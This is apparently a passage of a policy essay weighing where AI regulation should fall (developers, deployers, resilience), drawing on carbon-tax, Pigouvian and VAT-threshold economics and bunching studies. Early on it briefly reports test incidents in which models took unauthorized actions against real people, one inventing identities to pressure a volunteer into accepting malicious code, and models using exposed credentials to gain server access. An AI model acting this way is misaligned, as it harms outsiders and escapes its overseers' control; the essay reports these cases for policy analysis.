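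A rule that covers only developers could also miss the outsiders who test their models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of 122 test runs, models took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. One invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code for an open-source project, but the volunteer refused. A frontier law could cover such tests by making developers responsible for the conditions under which outsiders use their unreleased or unfiltered models. Anthropic has since set such requirements for its partners.

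### Harms that depend on the decision

Discrimination in hiring is much harder for a developer to prevent, because it can depend on the cutoff score an employer chooses. Suppose two employers use the same model to score job applications from 0 to 100. At each, 90 percent of male applicants and 88 percent of female applicants score above 50, but only 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women score above 70. If one employer interviews everyone above 50, it interviews men and women at almost the same rate. If the other interviews only those above 70, a man is one and a half times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

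A hiring model that takes off points for years out of work will lower the scores of many parents who stayed at home with children. Whether that penalty is justified depends partly on the job. Recent practice may be essential for a surgeon, but it matters little for stacking shelves. A developer with thousands of customers doesn't know what each job requires, who applied or where the employer set the cutoff. The employer knows all of this and can change the cutoff or ask a person to reread the rejected applications.

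The same is true of lending, where the bank controls the applicant's data and decides how to act on a score. It might respond to a low score by refusing the loan or merely by asking for another document.

Developers still have some responsibility here. If a model scores the same application lower when the applicant's name changes, every customer is exposed to the same fault, and the developer can test for it once on behalf of all of them. Small employers would struggle to find it. A firm might interview 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, but a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about half the time even if every applicant had the same 50% chance of an interview. Requiring such a firm to detect bias in its own results would do little good, but the firm could explain a rejection and correct an error, as Colorado's law requires.

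### The case for resilience

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to deliberate misuse. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They argue that the main defenses against misuse should be downstream of the model, because the harm usually depends on context that the model lacks.

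Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to steal a password. The criminal might use AI to collect public information about an employee and write a persuasive email. Neither task is malicious in itself, and a request for a phishing email can look exactly like a request for a marketing email. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest businesses. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better because they apply where the attack takes place. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons, where they would concentrate on screening purchases of dangerous materials.

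The approach called resilience strengthens the defenses of possible victims, often with public money, and helps whether or not the attacker used AI. It is easy to confuse with broad, light regulation because both act downstream of the developer, but broad regulation places duties on those who use AI. Those duties do little against phishing, because criminals will not comply with requirements such as filing an impact assessment.

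Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They write that keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands depends on a single chokepoint, which could disappear if one discovery made training much cheaper. Restrictions would also deny defenders useful tools. Programs that automatically find software flaws have been freely available for years, and defenders routinely use them to repair their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan do support some duties on developers, including transparency and audits, so they don't oppose everything in the frontier laws.

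A case from May 2026 shows downstream defense working, though with some luck. Google's security researchers found that criminals had used AI to write an attack on a popular tool for managing computer systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and a patch followed. But the criminals had made mistakes that probably interfered with their attack, and more competent criminals might have succeeded before the patch.

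### When downstream defenses may be too weak or too slow

According to Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay, the journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what they say about jobs but not their view of safety. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers, and that this could justify keeping some products off the market.

The severity of some harms is one reason to agree with him. An email filter that stops 99 percent of 10,000 phishing attempts lets 100 through, and most victims can recover. But if screening stops 99 of 100 attempts to make a pandemic virus, the remaining one could kill millions. Working instructions for such a virus are also dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so context matters less. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports the argument that developers can prevent such harms most efficiently, although it finds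 many criticisms of rules on models compelling.

AI attacks can also move faster than many users can fix their systems. OpenAI's models found exposed Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and had high-level access to several groups of the company's servers by July 12. Few hospitals could find and repair an unknown flaw in two days. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended, and that resilience needs many public bodies to work together, which the US government does badly.

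Critics of restrictions accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their main objection is that restrictions delay the spread of similar abilities by a few months at most. A few months may be enough to patch a known flaw, but not to replace a hospital's old computers. The two sides could therefore agree on a short delay for a model with new hacking abilities and still disagree about lasting limits.

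Developers sometimes have more context than the phishing example suggests. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can look for patterns across many requests from the same account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. The developer can't see these patterns when people download the weights and run the model themselves.

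The 2026 incidents weaken another part of the case for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to catch badly behaved systems in less important settings before trusting them with serious work. In these incidents, the harm happened in the less important setting itself, a test. But the damage was limited, and ordinary precautions would have prevented much of it, which fits their view that such misbehavior is an engineering problem.

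### Why a carbon tax works upstream

In climate policy, rules for a few suppliers can control a harm that almost everyone causes. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, worked out where the US government should collect a tax on greenhouse gases. About 80 percent of US emissions in 2006 came from burning fossil fuels. Personal vehicles alone produced about a sixth of the total, and measuring each vehicle's emissions would be impractical. But the fuel first passes through a small number of businesses, such as refineries. By taxing it there, the government could cover 80 percent of emissions at fewer than 3,000 collection points. Taxing some other sources as well would raise coverage to almost 90 percent at a modest extra cost.

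Taxing fuel suppliers works because a fuel's carbon content determines the harm it later causes, no matter who burns it or why. Natural gas releases about 54 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units of energy, crude oil about 74 and coal between 93 and 104. At an illustrative tax of $50 per metric ton, the supplier would owe $2.70 for that amount of gas, $3.70 for the oil and roughly $5 for the coal. Suppliers pass the tax on in their prices, so a driver who burns twice as much fuel pays twice as much tax without having to report it.

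Some fuel never burns. Refineries turn part of their oil into asphalt, for example, and the carbon stays in the road. Metcalf and Weisbach would give a tax credit for such products.

### Where the comparison fails for AI

Regulators could target the few frontier AI developers, much as they can target fuel suppliers, but no property of a model predicts its harm the way a fuel's carbon content predicts its emissions. The computation used to train a model is the same whether a customer uses the model to write a birthday card or a fraudulent invoice.

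Suppose people use a model a million times, and 1,000 of those uses are frauds that each cost a victim $1,000. The total harm is $1 million, or $1 per use on average. A tax of $1 per use would match the total harm but hardly reduce it. A fraudster who expects to gain $1,000 would still pay the dollar, while honest people would give up any use worth less than a dollar to them. A carbon tax avoids this problem because the charge on each gallon of fuel matches the harm from burning it.

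Credits would also be hard to copy, because nobody can certify in advance that a customer's requests will be harmless in the way an inspector can confirm that a refinery sold asphalt. The nearest equivalent is to give sensitive abilities only to customers the developer has vetted. Developers let AISI switch off the filters because they trusted it as a tester, and its incident shows that even a trusted customer can cause trouble.

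The comparison holds for faults shared by every copy of a model, but not for harm that comes from what a particular customer does. If better training makes a model less likely to attack real systems, every product that runs on it becomes safer, just as removing a contaminant at the refinery cleans every tank of fuel.

Metcalf and Weisbach also explain that the government should extend the tax to more taxpayers only while the benefit exceeds the added cost of collection. By the same reasoning, an AI law should add duties for deployers where they can prevent serious harm that developers cannot, and where checking on them is worth the expense.

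| Harm | Who can best prevent it | What a rule on someone else would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into outside systems during a test | The developer and any outside tester | A rule on deployers would apply to nobody, because no customer has the model yet |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | The developer, with sellers of dangerous materials as a second defense | A rule on deployers would miss an attacker who works alone and ignores the law |
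| Criminals use a model to find and attack unknown flaws in hospital software | The developer at first, by limiting access while software makers fix the flaws | A rule on hospitals would miss flaws that their staff don't know about and can't repair |
| A criminal uses a model to write phishing emails | Email providers and browser makers | A rule on developers would miss requests that look like ordinary marketing |
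| An employer or lender uses a model in a way that discriminates | The employer or lender | A rule on developers would miss the cutoff, the local data and the reason for the decision |

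## When does economic theory favor spreading a burden thinly?

Economists usually prefer a low tax on many things to a high tax on a few, because it wastes less. If complying with AI law were like paying a tax, the same reasoning would favor light requirements for every developer and deployer. But governments levy most taxes to raise money, whereas they write safety rules to change what people do, and this difference reverses much of the argument.

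### Why a broad tax base wastes less

A tax can cost the public more than the money it raises. Suppose a café charges $3 for a coffee, which just covers its costs, and a $1 tax raises the price to $4. A customer who would have paid up to $3.60 now goes without. She loses the 60 cents of value she would have gained, and the government collects nothing from her. Economists call the total of such losses the excess burden of the tax, or its deadweight loss.

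Let B be the tax base, meaning the amount people spent on the taxed goods before the tax, and let t be the tax rate. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly buyers respond to the price. If e is 0.5, a 10 percent increase in price reduces purchases by 5 percent. The tax therefore stops purchases worth about e × t × B. Some of the buyers who give up hardly cared about the purchase and lose almost nothing, while the most reluctant lose nearly the full tax, so the average loss is about half the tax rate for each dollar of lost purchases. The excess burden is then ½ × e × t² × B. To raise revenue of R, the government must set t at about R/B, which gives:

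excess burden ≈ ½ × e × R² / B

Suppose the government needs revenue of 10 and e is 0.5. With a tax base of 100, it can charge 10 percent, and the excess burden is 0.25. With a tax base of 20, it has to charge 50 percent, and the excess burden is 1.25, five times as much for the same revenue. The higher rate stops a larger share of purchases, including ones that people valued more.

The formula understates the damage from the narrow tax because it leaves out the revenue lost when people buy less. If purchases fell in a straight line as the price rose, a 50 percent tax on the base of 20 would raise only 7.5. The government would have to charge 100 percent to collect its 10, and the excess burden would be 5.

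As with a carbon tax, the government should broaden the tax base only while the benefit exceeds the added cost of collection. *Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) describes earlier models by Shlomo Yitzhaki and by Wilson in which that benefit is the reduction in excess burden.

### Ramsey's rule and Pigou's charge

If buyers respond more strongly to the price of some goods than others, a uniform tax rate is not the least wasteful way to raise money. Frank Ramsey worked on this problem in the 1920s, and the best-known result is the inverse-elasticity rule, which says the tax rate on each good should be inversely proportional to its elasticity of demand. Goods that people will buy anyway therefore bear the highest rates.

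Suppose people spend 50 on salt, with an elasticity of 0.25, and 50 on restaurant meals, with an elasticity of 1. A 10 percent tax on both raises 10 and has an excess burden of about 0.31. Under the rule, the tax would be 16 percent on salt and 4 percent on meals, which also raises 10 but reduces the excess burden to 0.20. In this simple form, the rule assumes that the price of one good doesn't affect demand for another. It also doesn't account for fairness, which matters because poor people spend much of their income on necessities like salt.

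The British economist Arthur Pigou studied a different kind of tax, a charge on activities that harm other people. The charge should equal the harm. If a factory does $4 of damage to its neighbors with each item it makes, a $4 charge will stop it from making any item whose value exceeds its production cost by less than $4. The charge is meant to prevent those sales, because each would do more harm than good.

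The narrow tax in the example above can do better than the broad one when the good it targets causes harm. Suppose people spend $20 of their $100 on a dirty fuel that does 50 cents of damage per dollar spent, and the rest of their spending is harmless. The 50 percent tax on fuel alone cuts fuel purchases by $5, which prevents $2.50 of damage and costs buyers $1.25, for a net gain of $1.25. The 10 percent tax on everything cuts fuel purchases by only $1, which prevents $0.50 of damage and costs buyers $0.25, for a net gain of $0.25. The narrow tax therefore produces five times the net gain when the government wants less pollution, although it wasted five times as much when the government only wanted revenue.

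### Why a safety rule is more like Pigou's charge

A legislator who requires developers to isolate their test environments wants to change their behavior. Imposing the same requirement on a bakery that uses AI to write its menus would prevent almost no harm, even if it cost the bakery little. Ramsey's rule is an especially poor guide here because it would put the heaviest burden on those who will change their behavior least.

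Compliance also uses up resources in a way that taxes do not. If a firm pays $10,000 in tax, the government can spend that money on something else, but if the firm spends $10,000 of staff time on a risk assessment, the public gets only whatever safety the assessment produces. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) shows that this can make a weak rule worse than a plain tax. If complying costs a firm at least as much per unit of output as the harm it prevents, any net benefit must come from discouraging output, and a tax on output would do that without using up the resources.

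Still, Pigou's charge would be hard to apply to AI because AI's harm, unlike carbon's, depends on how it is used. *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities* (Kang, 2024) finds that bans and mandates can be the best policy when the government can tax a good but not the harm it causes. So the case for regulating AI with rules rather than charges is fairly strong, but by Pigou's principle, the burden of those rules should still fall where it prevents the most harm.

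### Sharing the work among similar firms

One part of the argument for broad taxes does apply to safety. Each further reduction in harm usually costs a firm more than the last. A testing team may find the obvious faults in its first week and then need months to find the next few. So if many firms can reduce a harm equally well, the total cost is lower when each does a little than when one does everything.

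A simple model with invented numbers shows how far this goes. Suppose that x units of effort by a firm reduce harm by h × x and cost the firm ½x² + F, where F is the fixed cost of complying at all. A government wants to reduce harm by 1,000, every firm has an h of 10, and F is 2.

| Firms covered | Effort by each firm | Total cost of effort | Total fixed cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 2 | 5,002 |
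| 10 | 10 | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

Spreading the work from 1 firm to 50 reduces the total cost by 96 percent. Beyond 50, the extra fixed costs outweigh the savings, and with 500 firms almost all of the money goes on fixed costs. Without fixed costs, adding firms would always reduce the total. Theory therefore favors a thin burden when firms are about equally able to prevent the harm, when each additional unit of effort costs a firm more than the last, and when the fixed cost of compliance is low.

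### One developer and 1,000 deployers

AI companies differ greatly in how much harm they can prevent. In the same made-up model, suppose each unit of effort prevents h of harm, where h is 100 for a single developer and 1 for each of 1,000 deployers. A firm that has already done x units pays about x for the next one, so it should do h units in total. This prevents h² of harm at a cost of ½h² + F, for a net benefit of ½h² − F. Covering the firm is therefore worthwhile only if h² is greater than 2F.

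If F is 2, regulating the developer produces a net benefit of 4,998. Regulating a deployer prevents 1 of harm and costs 2.5, a net loss of 1.5. Covering all 1,000 deployers would lose 1,500, so the law should exempt them. If F is only 0.1, regulating each deployer produces a net benefit of 0.4, or 400 for all of them. Regulating deployers breaks even when F is 0.5.

The developer matters most because the benefit of regulating a firm depends on the square of h. Each unit of the developer's effort prevents 100 times as much harm as a deployer's, so regulating the developer is worth 10,000 times as much before fixed costs. Even with no fixed costs, all 1,000 deployers together could add only 500 to the developer's 5,000. Requiring the same effort from every firm would be much worse than tailoring the effort to each firm. With F at 0.1, the best uniform level is about 1.1 units per firm, which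 gives a net benefit of about 504, compared with 5,400 when each firm's effort is set at the best level for that firm.

The average h can be misleading, though, because deployers differ. Suppose that 200 of the deployers have an h of 5, perhaps because they use AI to screen job applicants, and the other 800 have an h of 0 because they use it to write advertisements. The average is still 1, but regulating the 200 adds 2,100 even with F at 2. This is a good argument for rules that apply to particular uses, like those in Colorado and California, as long as the listed uses are the ones where deployers can prevent harm.

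The model's simplifications could change the answer. It adds up the harm that each firm prevents, although a developer's work may make a deployer's redundant (if the developer removes a bias, the employer has less to find). It also assumes that the government knows h for each firm and that every firm keeps using AI whatever the law costs it. Kaplow's work on exemptions shows how much depends on this last assumption.

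### Exempting small taxpayers

Economists have studied small-firm exemptions most closely for the value-added tax (VAT), under which a business charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it has paid on its purchases. Most countries don't require businesses with sales below a threshold to register. According to Satterthwaite's *On the Threshold*, VAT economists broadly agree that high thresholds are more efficient than low ones, but actual thresholds tend to be low.

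In *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, Keen and Mintz (2004) derived a simple rule for when firm sizes are fixed. The government should weigh the revenue from a firm against the cost of collecting it. Suppose a dollar of revenue is worth $1.25 to the public because the government would otherwise have to raise it in a more wasteful way. A shop with $100,000 in sales and $40,000 in value added pays $4,000 under a 10 percent tax, so the public gains $1,000 from the transfer. If complying costs the shop $750 and administration costs the government $200 (worth $250 at $1.25 per dollar), the total cost equals the $1,000 gain, and $100,000 is the right threshold.

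Estimates based on real data also favor generous exemptions. The Tax Policy Center's *How would small businesses be treated under VAT* reports a calculation by US Treasury economists that the best exemption threshold for a 10 percent American VAT would be about $200,000 in sales, which would exempt about 43 million businesses. *Optimal tax base with administrative fixed costs* (Gauthier 2012) uses British data and finds that a government should tax a category of goods only if the revenue is at least ten times the fixed cost of administering the tax.

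A safety law that copied these ratios would be too generous to small firms. When a government exempts a shop from VAT, the shop keeps the money, so the public loses only the extra 25 cents that each dollar would have been worth in public hands. When it exempts a firm from a safety rule, the victims bear any extra harm in full. Preventing a dollar of harm can therefore justify up to a dollar of compliance cost, whereas $4,000 of VAT revenue from the shop justified only about $950.

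Small firms also sometimes join a system that exempts them. The Tax Policy Center notes that in Australia in 2010–11, 37 percent of businesses had sales below the VAT threshold, but 92 percent of all businesses registered. Many business customers prefer registered suppliers because they can claim credit for the tax those suppliers charge. Small AI companies might similarly adopt safety practices the law doesn't require of them if large customers insisted.

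### Tiers and cutoffs

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) extends this reasoning from revenue to harm. In its model, a regulator taxes a harmful activity, and both the firm and the regulator bear administrative costs. Firms differ in size because some have better managers. When large firms can comply more cheaply for their size, a tiered scheme can leave some people better off than a uniform one would, and nobody worse off.

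A later article by C. Stephen Bradford reached a similar conclusion about complete exemptions. The benefits of regulating a firm grow with its size, but some of the costs are fixed, so below some size the costs must exceed the benefits. According to *Does Size Matter?*, AcaWiki's summary of the article, if there were no fixed costs, whether to exempt small firms would depend on the particular rule. Bradford thought the absence of fixed costs was unrealistic, because even finding out what a rule requires takes time.

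Kaplow points out that Brock and Evans assumed the government can tell how productive each firm is. A real government sees only a firm's sales, staff or output, all of which the firm can change. Dharmapala and his co-authors therefore studied a government that observes only output. In their model, a firm pays to enter an industry, learns how productive it is and then decides how much to produce. The government can tax output, charge each firm a fixed fee and exempt firms below a cutoff.

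If the government taxes every firm, it should charge each one a fee equal to the cost of dealing with one more taxpayer. This is Pigou's principle again, where the harm is the work each firm creates for the tax office. Exempting firms below a size cutoff saves some of that work, but firms that would have been slightly above the cutoff reduce their output to qualify. This leaves a gap between small and large firms, which Dharmapala and colleagues call the "missing middle". They show that a government may be right to accept this gap if administrative costs are high relative to the tax it collects.

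They also found that a very small exemption does more harm than good. If the cutoff is so low that every firm would otherwise produce more than the exempt amount, the few firms that shrink to reach it lose nearly as much profit as they save in tax, and the government loses the revenue. This result may matter less for AI, because many deployers are tiny and would fall below almost any cutoff without changing anything.

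Dharmapala and colleagues suggest lower taxes for firms just above the cutoff, so that growing past it costs less. Douglas and Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, an Australian Treasury article, see the same tension in regulation generally, where tiers can increase a rule's net benefit but can also discourage small firms from growing.

### Why costly rules need not mean larger exemptions

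Kaplow shows that when firms can change their output or close, a rule that costs more to obey should not necessarily exempt more firms.

In his model, every unit of output does some harm, and regulated firms do less harm per unit than exempt ones. Compliance has a fixed cost and a cost per unit. If the government exempts firms below a certain output, the most productive firms stay large and comply, and the least productive stay below the limit as they would have anyway. Those in between cut their output to exactly the limit or hold it there.

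Now suppose the government raises the limit slightly. The regulated firm that was closest to shrinking to avoid regulation now does so and becomes exempt. Say it saves $30,000 a year in compliance costs. Because the firm was already on the verge of shrinking, it must also lose about $30,000 a year in profit on the sales it gives up. The saving and the loss cancel out for both the firm and society, so the net effect on society is the change in harm.

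The firm's total harm can rise or fall. Suppose it used to make 100 units that each did $200 of harm, for a total of $20,000, and now makes 60. If each unregulated unit does $300 of harm, the total falls to $18,000, but at $500 it rises to $30,000. When the limit rises, firms already at the limit also expand a little, which increases both their profits and the harm they do.

Compliance costs still have an indirect effect, because they determine which firm is on the verge of shrinking. When these costs rise, it is a larger and more productive firm. Kaplow found that this might justify a higher or lower limit, depending on how much harm each kind of output does and the number of firms of each size.

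The best exemption can even be zero, however expensive the rule is. Suppose a small workshop earns $5,000 a year, does $8,000 of damage, and would have to spend $6,000 to comply. Without an exemption it closes, and society is $3,000 better off. If compliance cost $60,000, the gain would still be $3,000, because the workshop would close rather than pay.

This can reverse the conclusion about the deployers when F is 2. Suppose each deployer gains 1 from using AI and causes 3 of harm. Complying would cost it 2.5, so it stops using AI. Society gains 2 for each deployer that stops, or 2,000 in all, rather than losing 1,500 as calculated earlier. But if each deployer gains 10 from using AI, it will pay to comply, and the loss of 1,500 is correct.

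Kaplow's argument is therefore strongest for activities that do more harm than good when unregulated. One example might be a small company that trained a model capable of helping to design a virus but couldn't afford to protect it from theft. The argument is weaker for businesses that use AI to sort job or loan applications, since many of them probably gain more from it than others lose. If paperwork drove those businesses away from AI, that would be a drawback of the law rather than a benefit.

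It also raises a doubt about exemptions based on revenue, such as the $500 million threshold for most of the duties in California's SB 53. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but having few customers doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous. Kaplow adds that small firms often cannot pay for the damage they cause, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them less. This is a standard reason for having safety rules, and it applies most strongly to the firms that legislators tend to exempt.

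Kaplow also shows that a rule's main benefit can come from firms shrinking to avoid it, though most people see such avoidance as a failure. If every developer kept its models just below a compute threshold, nobody would have to comply, but the public would still gain if the smaller models were safer and little of value was lost. How companies behave near thresholds and how much harmful activity moves to exempt firms are empirical questions.

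Kaplow proves that his results can occur, but not that they usually do. He assumes that harm is proportional to output, which suits a polluting factory better than AI. He also finds that a government could do better than any exemption by taxing regulated and exempt output at rates equal to the harm each causes. Firms could then decide for themselves whether to comply. For AI, setting those rates again raises the problem of measuring the harm in advance.

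A regulator could also grant exemptions case by case. Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues found in *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* that this can improve an inflexible rule, and perhaps reduce pollution, by shifting pollution control to firms that can do it more cheaply. These results hold only if the regulator is fully informed and wants nothing but the public good.

### What compliance costs firms of different sizes

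These models depend heavily on the size of fixed costs, but few researchers have measured compliance costs across a whole economy. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) did so in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the scores with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wages spent on compliance.

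The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance by the strictest measure, and 3.33 percent by a broad one that includes tax paperwork. By the strictest measure, the share rose from about 1.1 percent at the smallest firms to 1.67 percent at firms with around 500 employees, then fell at larger firms. The share at mid-sized firms was about 18 percent higher than at the largest firms.

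The figure for small firms is probably low because many rules already exempt them, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that fixed costs hurt small firms most. To test this explanation, Trebbi and colleagues separated tasks that respond to new rules from tasks that respond to more enforcement. They tracked changes in the rules using agencies' estimates of compliance hours, and enforcement using the number of regulatory staff at each agency. The tasks linked to rules accounted for about 97 percent of the difference between the smallest firms and mid-sized ones. Spending on the tasks linked to enforcement hardly varied with firm size, which is evidence against the theory that the figure is low because small firms hide from inspectors.

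Fixed costs show up more clearly among larger firms. The share of compliance work done by specialists almost triples between firms with 50 employees and those with 5,000. A large company can keep a compliance officer busy all year, while a small one has to take a manager away from other work. Firms that operate in several states also spend more on compliance than single-state firms of the same size, which gives some support to complaints about conflicting state laws.

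According to the research Douglas and Pejoska surveyed, small firms bear a larger burden relative to their size when a rule makes the same demands on everyone. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which the smallest firms spent about twice as large a share of their turnover on paperwork and tax compliance as the largest firms did.

Trebbi and colleagues' figures leave out spending on outside lawyers and consultants, although surveys put this at only 3 percent of compliance spending in finance and 9 percent in manufacturing. The figures also omit the one-time cost of learning the rules, which may be the largest part of F for a new AI law, and they cannot include firms that never opened because of regulation. Trebbi and colleagues did not try to measure what the rules achieved, and their data end in 2014, before any of the AI laws existed.

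The figures can still give a sense of scale. If wages average $60,000, a firm with 10 employees would spend about $6,600 a year on compliance with all regulation, and a firm with 500 employees about $500,000. A new AI rule with a fixed cost of $9,000 would more than double the small firm's spending and add less than 2 percent to the larger firm's. If the small firm could instead comply for $200 by copying a standard notice from a government website, its spending would rise by about 3 percent.

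## How do firms respond to a size threshold?

When a law applies only to firms above a certain size, some firms stay just below that size to avoid it. Economists have studied this mostly in tax and employment law, where official records cover very large numbers of people and firms. Their results suggest that a threshold in an AI law would barely affect the leading developers but might hold back a few of the companies that trail them.

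### A $500 million example

A notch is a point at which a small change in size causes a jump in a firm's obligations. Suppose a rule costs a company $2 million a year once its revenue reaches $500 million, and the company's profit before that cost is 10 percent of its revenue.

| Revenue | Profit before the cost of the rule | Profit after it |
|---|---|---|
| Just under $500 million | $50 million | $50 million, because the rule doesn't apply |
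| $510 million | $51 million | $49 million |
| $520 million | $52 million | $50 million |
| $530 million | $53 million | $51 million |

A company that could take in between $500 million and $520 million therefore makes more profit by staying below $500 million. The width of this range is the cost of the rule divided by the profit margin. If the rule cost $20 million, the range would extend to $700 million. If it cost $2 million but the margin were only 2 percent, the range would extend to $600 million.

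Companies that could grow a little beyond $520 million may also hold back, because a firm's last sales are often its least profitable. Suppose a company could reach $530 million, but the last $30 million would earn only a 5 percent profit. Those sales would add $1.5 million in profit but trigger a $2 million cost.

When an unusual number of firms sit just below a threshold, economists call it bunching. Notches cause more of it than kinks, where a tax rate rises only on the amount above the line. Someone who earns one dollar above a kink pays the higher rate on that dollar alone, so they have little reason to stop exactly at the line.

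### Counting the missing firms

Nobody can observe how large a firm would have been without the threshold, so researchers estimate it from the distribution of firm sizes. They sort firms into narrow size bands and count the firms in each. Then they fit a smooth curve to the counts in bands well away from the threshold and extend it across the bands near the threshold. The curve shows roughly how many firms each band would contain without the threshold.

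Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms in every £1,000 band of sales, but the three bands just below the threshold contain 150, 160 and 190. That is 200 more firms than predicted, or two bands' worth, so the bunching estimate is 2. These extra firms must have come from above the threshold. If the four bands above it contain only 50 firms each, 200 are missing there, which matches the excess below. When the totals don't match, researchers widen the range counted as missing firms above the threshold until they do.

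Liu, Lockwood and colleagues applied this method to the United Kingdom's value-added tax in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*. They linked VAT and corporation tax records for almost a million companies from 2004 to 2015, when the sales threshold above which a business had to register rose from £58,000 to £81,000. The bunching estimate was 1.36, meaning the number of extra companies below the threshold equaled the number normally found in a band of sales about £1,360 wide. These extra companies were within about £14,000 of the threshold, and the shortfall extended about £24,000 above it.

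The method assumes that nothing but the threshold would make firms cluster there. This assumption fails if people favor round numbers and legislators set thresholds at them. In Pakistan, self-employed people often report their income in round thousands of rupees, and the tax thresholds are also round numbers. Researchers had to separate rounding from responses to the tax, for example by looking only at people who did not round.

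### Why many people ignore a notch

Pakistan's income tax had unusually many notches, which are thresholds above which a higher tax rate applies to all of a person's income. At 500,000 rupees, a self-employed person who earned one more rupee owed another 12,500 in tax, and had to earn more than 12,500 extra to come out ahead. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) used government tax records to study how taxpayers responded. A later version of the study, in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, covers about 4 million returns from 2006 to 2009.

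The later version found bunching below every notch. Using bands of 500 rupees, it estimated bunching of 1.7 to 5.5 at the four notches from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees among self-employed people who did not round their incomes. The most responsive people reduced their reported income by about 10 percent. Wage earners, who also faced smaller notches, bunched much less, with estimates between 0.3 and 0.8.

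Many other people stayed just above a notch, where they could have worked less and taken home more. If everyone had responded, this range would have been empty. By comparing the number of people there with the number the curve predicted, Kleven and Waseem estimated that 51 to 86 percent of the self-employed and up to 90 percent of wage earners did not respond. If nothing had stopped them from responding, bunching would have been two to seven times as large among the self-employed and up to ten times as large among wage earners.

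Many wage earners have fixed hours and pay, so they can't easily earn slightly less. Some people also seem to have misunderstood the rates, because the tax bill on their return did not match their stated income. This mismatch appeared on the returns of roughly 15 to 30 percent of people just above a notch, but only 5 to 10 percent of those just below.

Bunching among Pakistani taxpayers also grew as they gained experience. Almost everyone who had been in the losing range left it within three years, although newcomers replaced some of them. Studies done soon after a law takes effect may therefore underestimate how many firms will eventually bunch. Companies with lawyers and accountants will probably learn faster than these taxpayers did.

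### Real shrinkage and false reports

A firm can get below a size threshold by shrinking, which means giving up some of the regulated activity. It can also underreport its size or split into several smaller firms on paper, which lets it avoid the duties without changing what it does. Both responses produce the same cluster of firms below the threshold, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

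The best evidence of real shrinkage comes from France, where many employment rules start at 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and report monthly to the government on its employment contracts. It also faces higher costs if it dismisses ten or more workers together. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Its main estimates cover manufacturing firms in 2000.

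In most countries, the number of firms falls with size in a regular pattern called a power law. French manufacturing followed this pattern up to about 46 employees. There were more firms than the pattern predicts from there to 49, then a sharp drop at 50 and fewer firms than predicted up to about 58. The pattern resumed at about 59 employees, but at a lower level. Garicano and his co-authors inferred from this lasting drop that the rules raise the cost of employing each worker by about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. This estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly firms become less efficient as they grow, and other plausible assumptions gave results from 0.7 to 5.9 percent.

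By their main estimate, a firm that hires its fiftieth worker pays a new cost of about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage. At 59 employees the cost is about €13,900 a year, while separate accounting data suggest that growing from 49 to 59 employees brings in about €13,500 in extra profit. A French firm that could employ 59 people therefore gains almost nothing by crossing the threshold, much like the company in the example that could reach $520 million.

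Two findings suggest that French firms actually held back on hiring. Firms just below 50 employees were more productive than the general trend predicted, which we would expect if some capable managers had stopped hiring. Firms also tended to stay at that size. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number for two years running, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47.

Garicano and colleagues doubt that false reporting explains much of the pattern, because unions and officials watch for it and employers who lie face large fines or prison. They also considered whether firms split up to avoid the rules, and concluded that this did not change their results. Some uncertainty remains because the drop at 50 employees is less clear in payroll records than in tax records.

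This bunching did little damage by itself. If wages could adjust freely, the French rules would cost about 1.3 percent of national income, but only 0.02 percentage points of that would come from lost production and the rest from compliance. Because French wages are less flexible than that, the estimated loss rises to about 3.4 percent, mainly from unemployment. These figures leave out any benefits of the rules, such as fewer accidents at work, and any effect on innovation.

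For Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem partly separated real changes from false reports by using wage figures from employers, who have less reason to understate them. In the 2012 version of their study, they concluded that about two-thirds of the response by wage earners was real. They could not make the same comparison for the self-employed, who report their own income.

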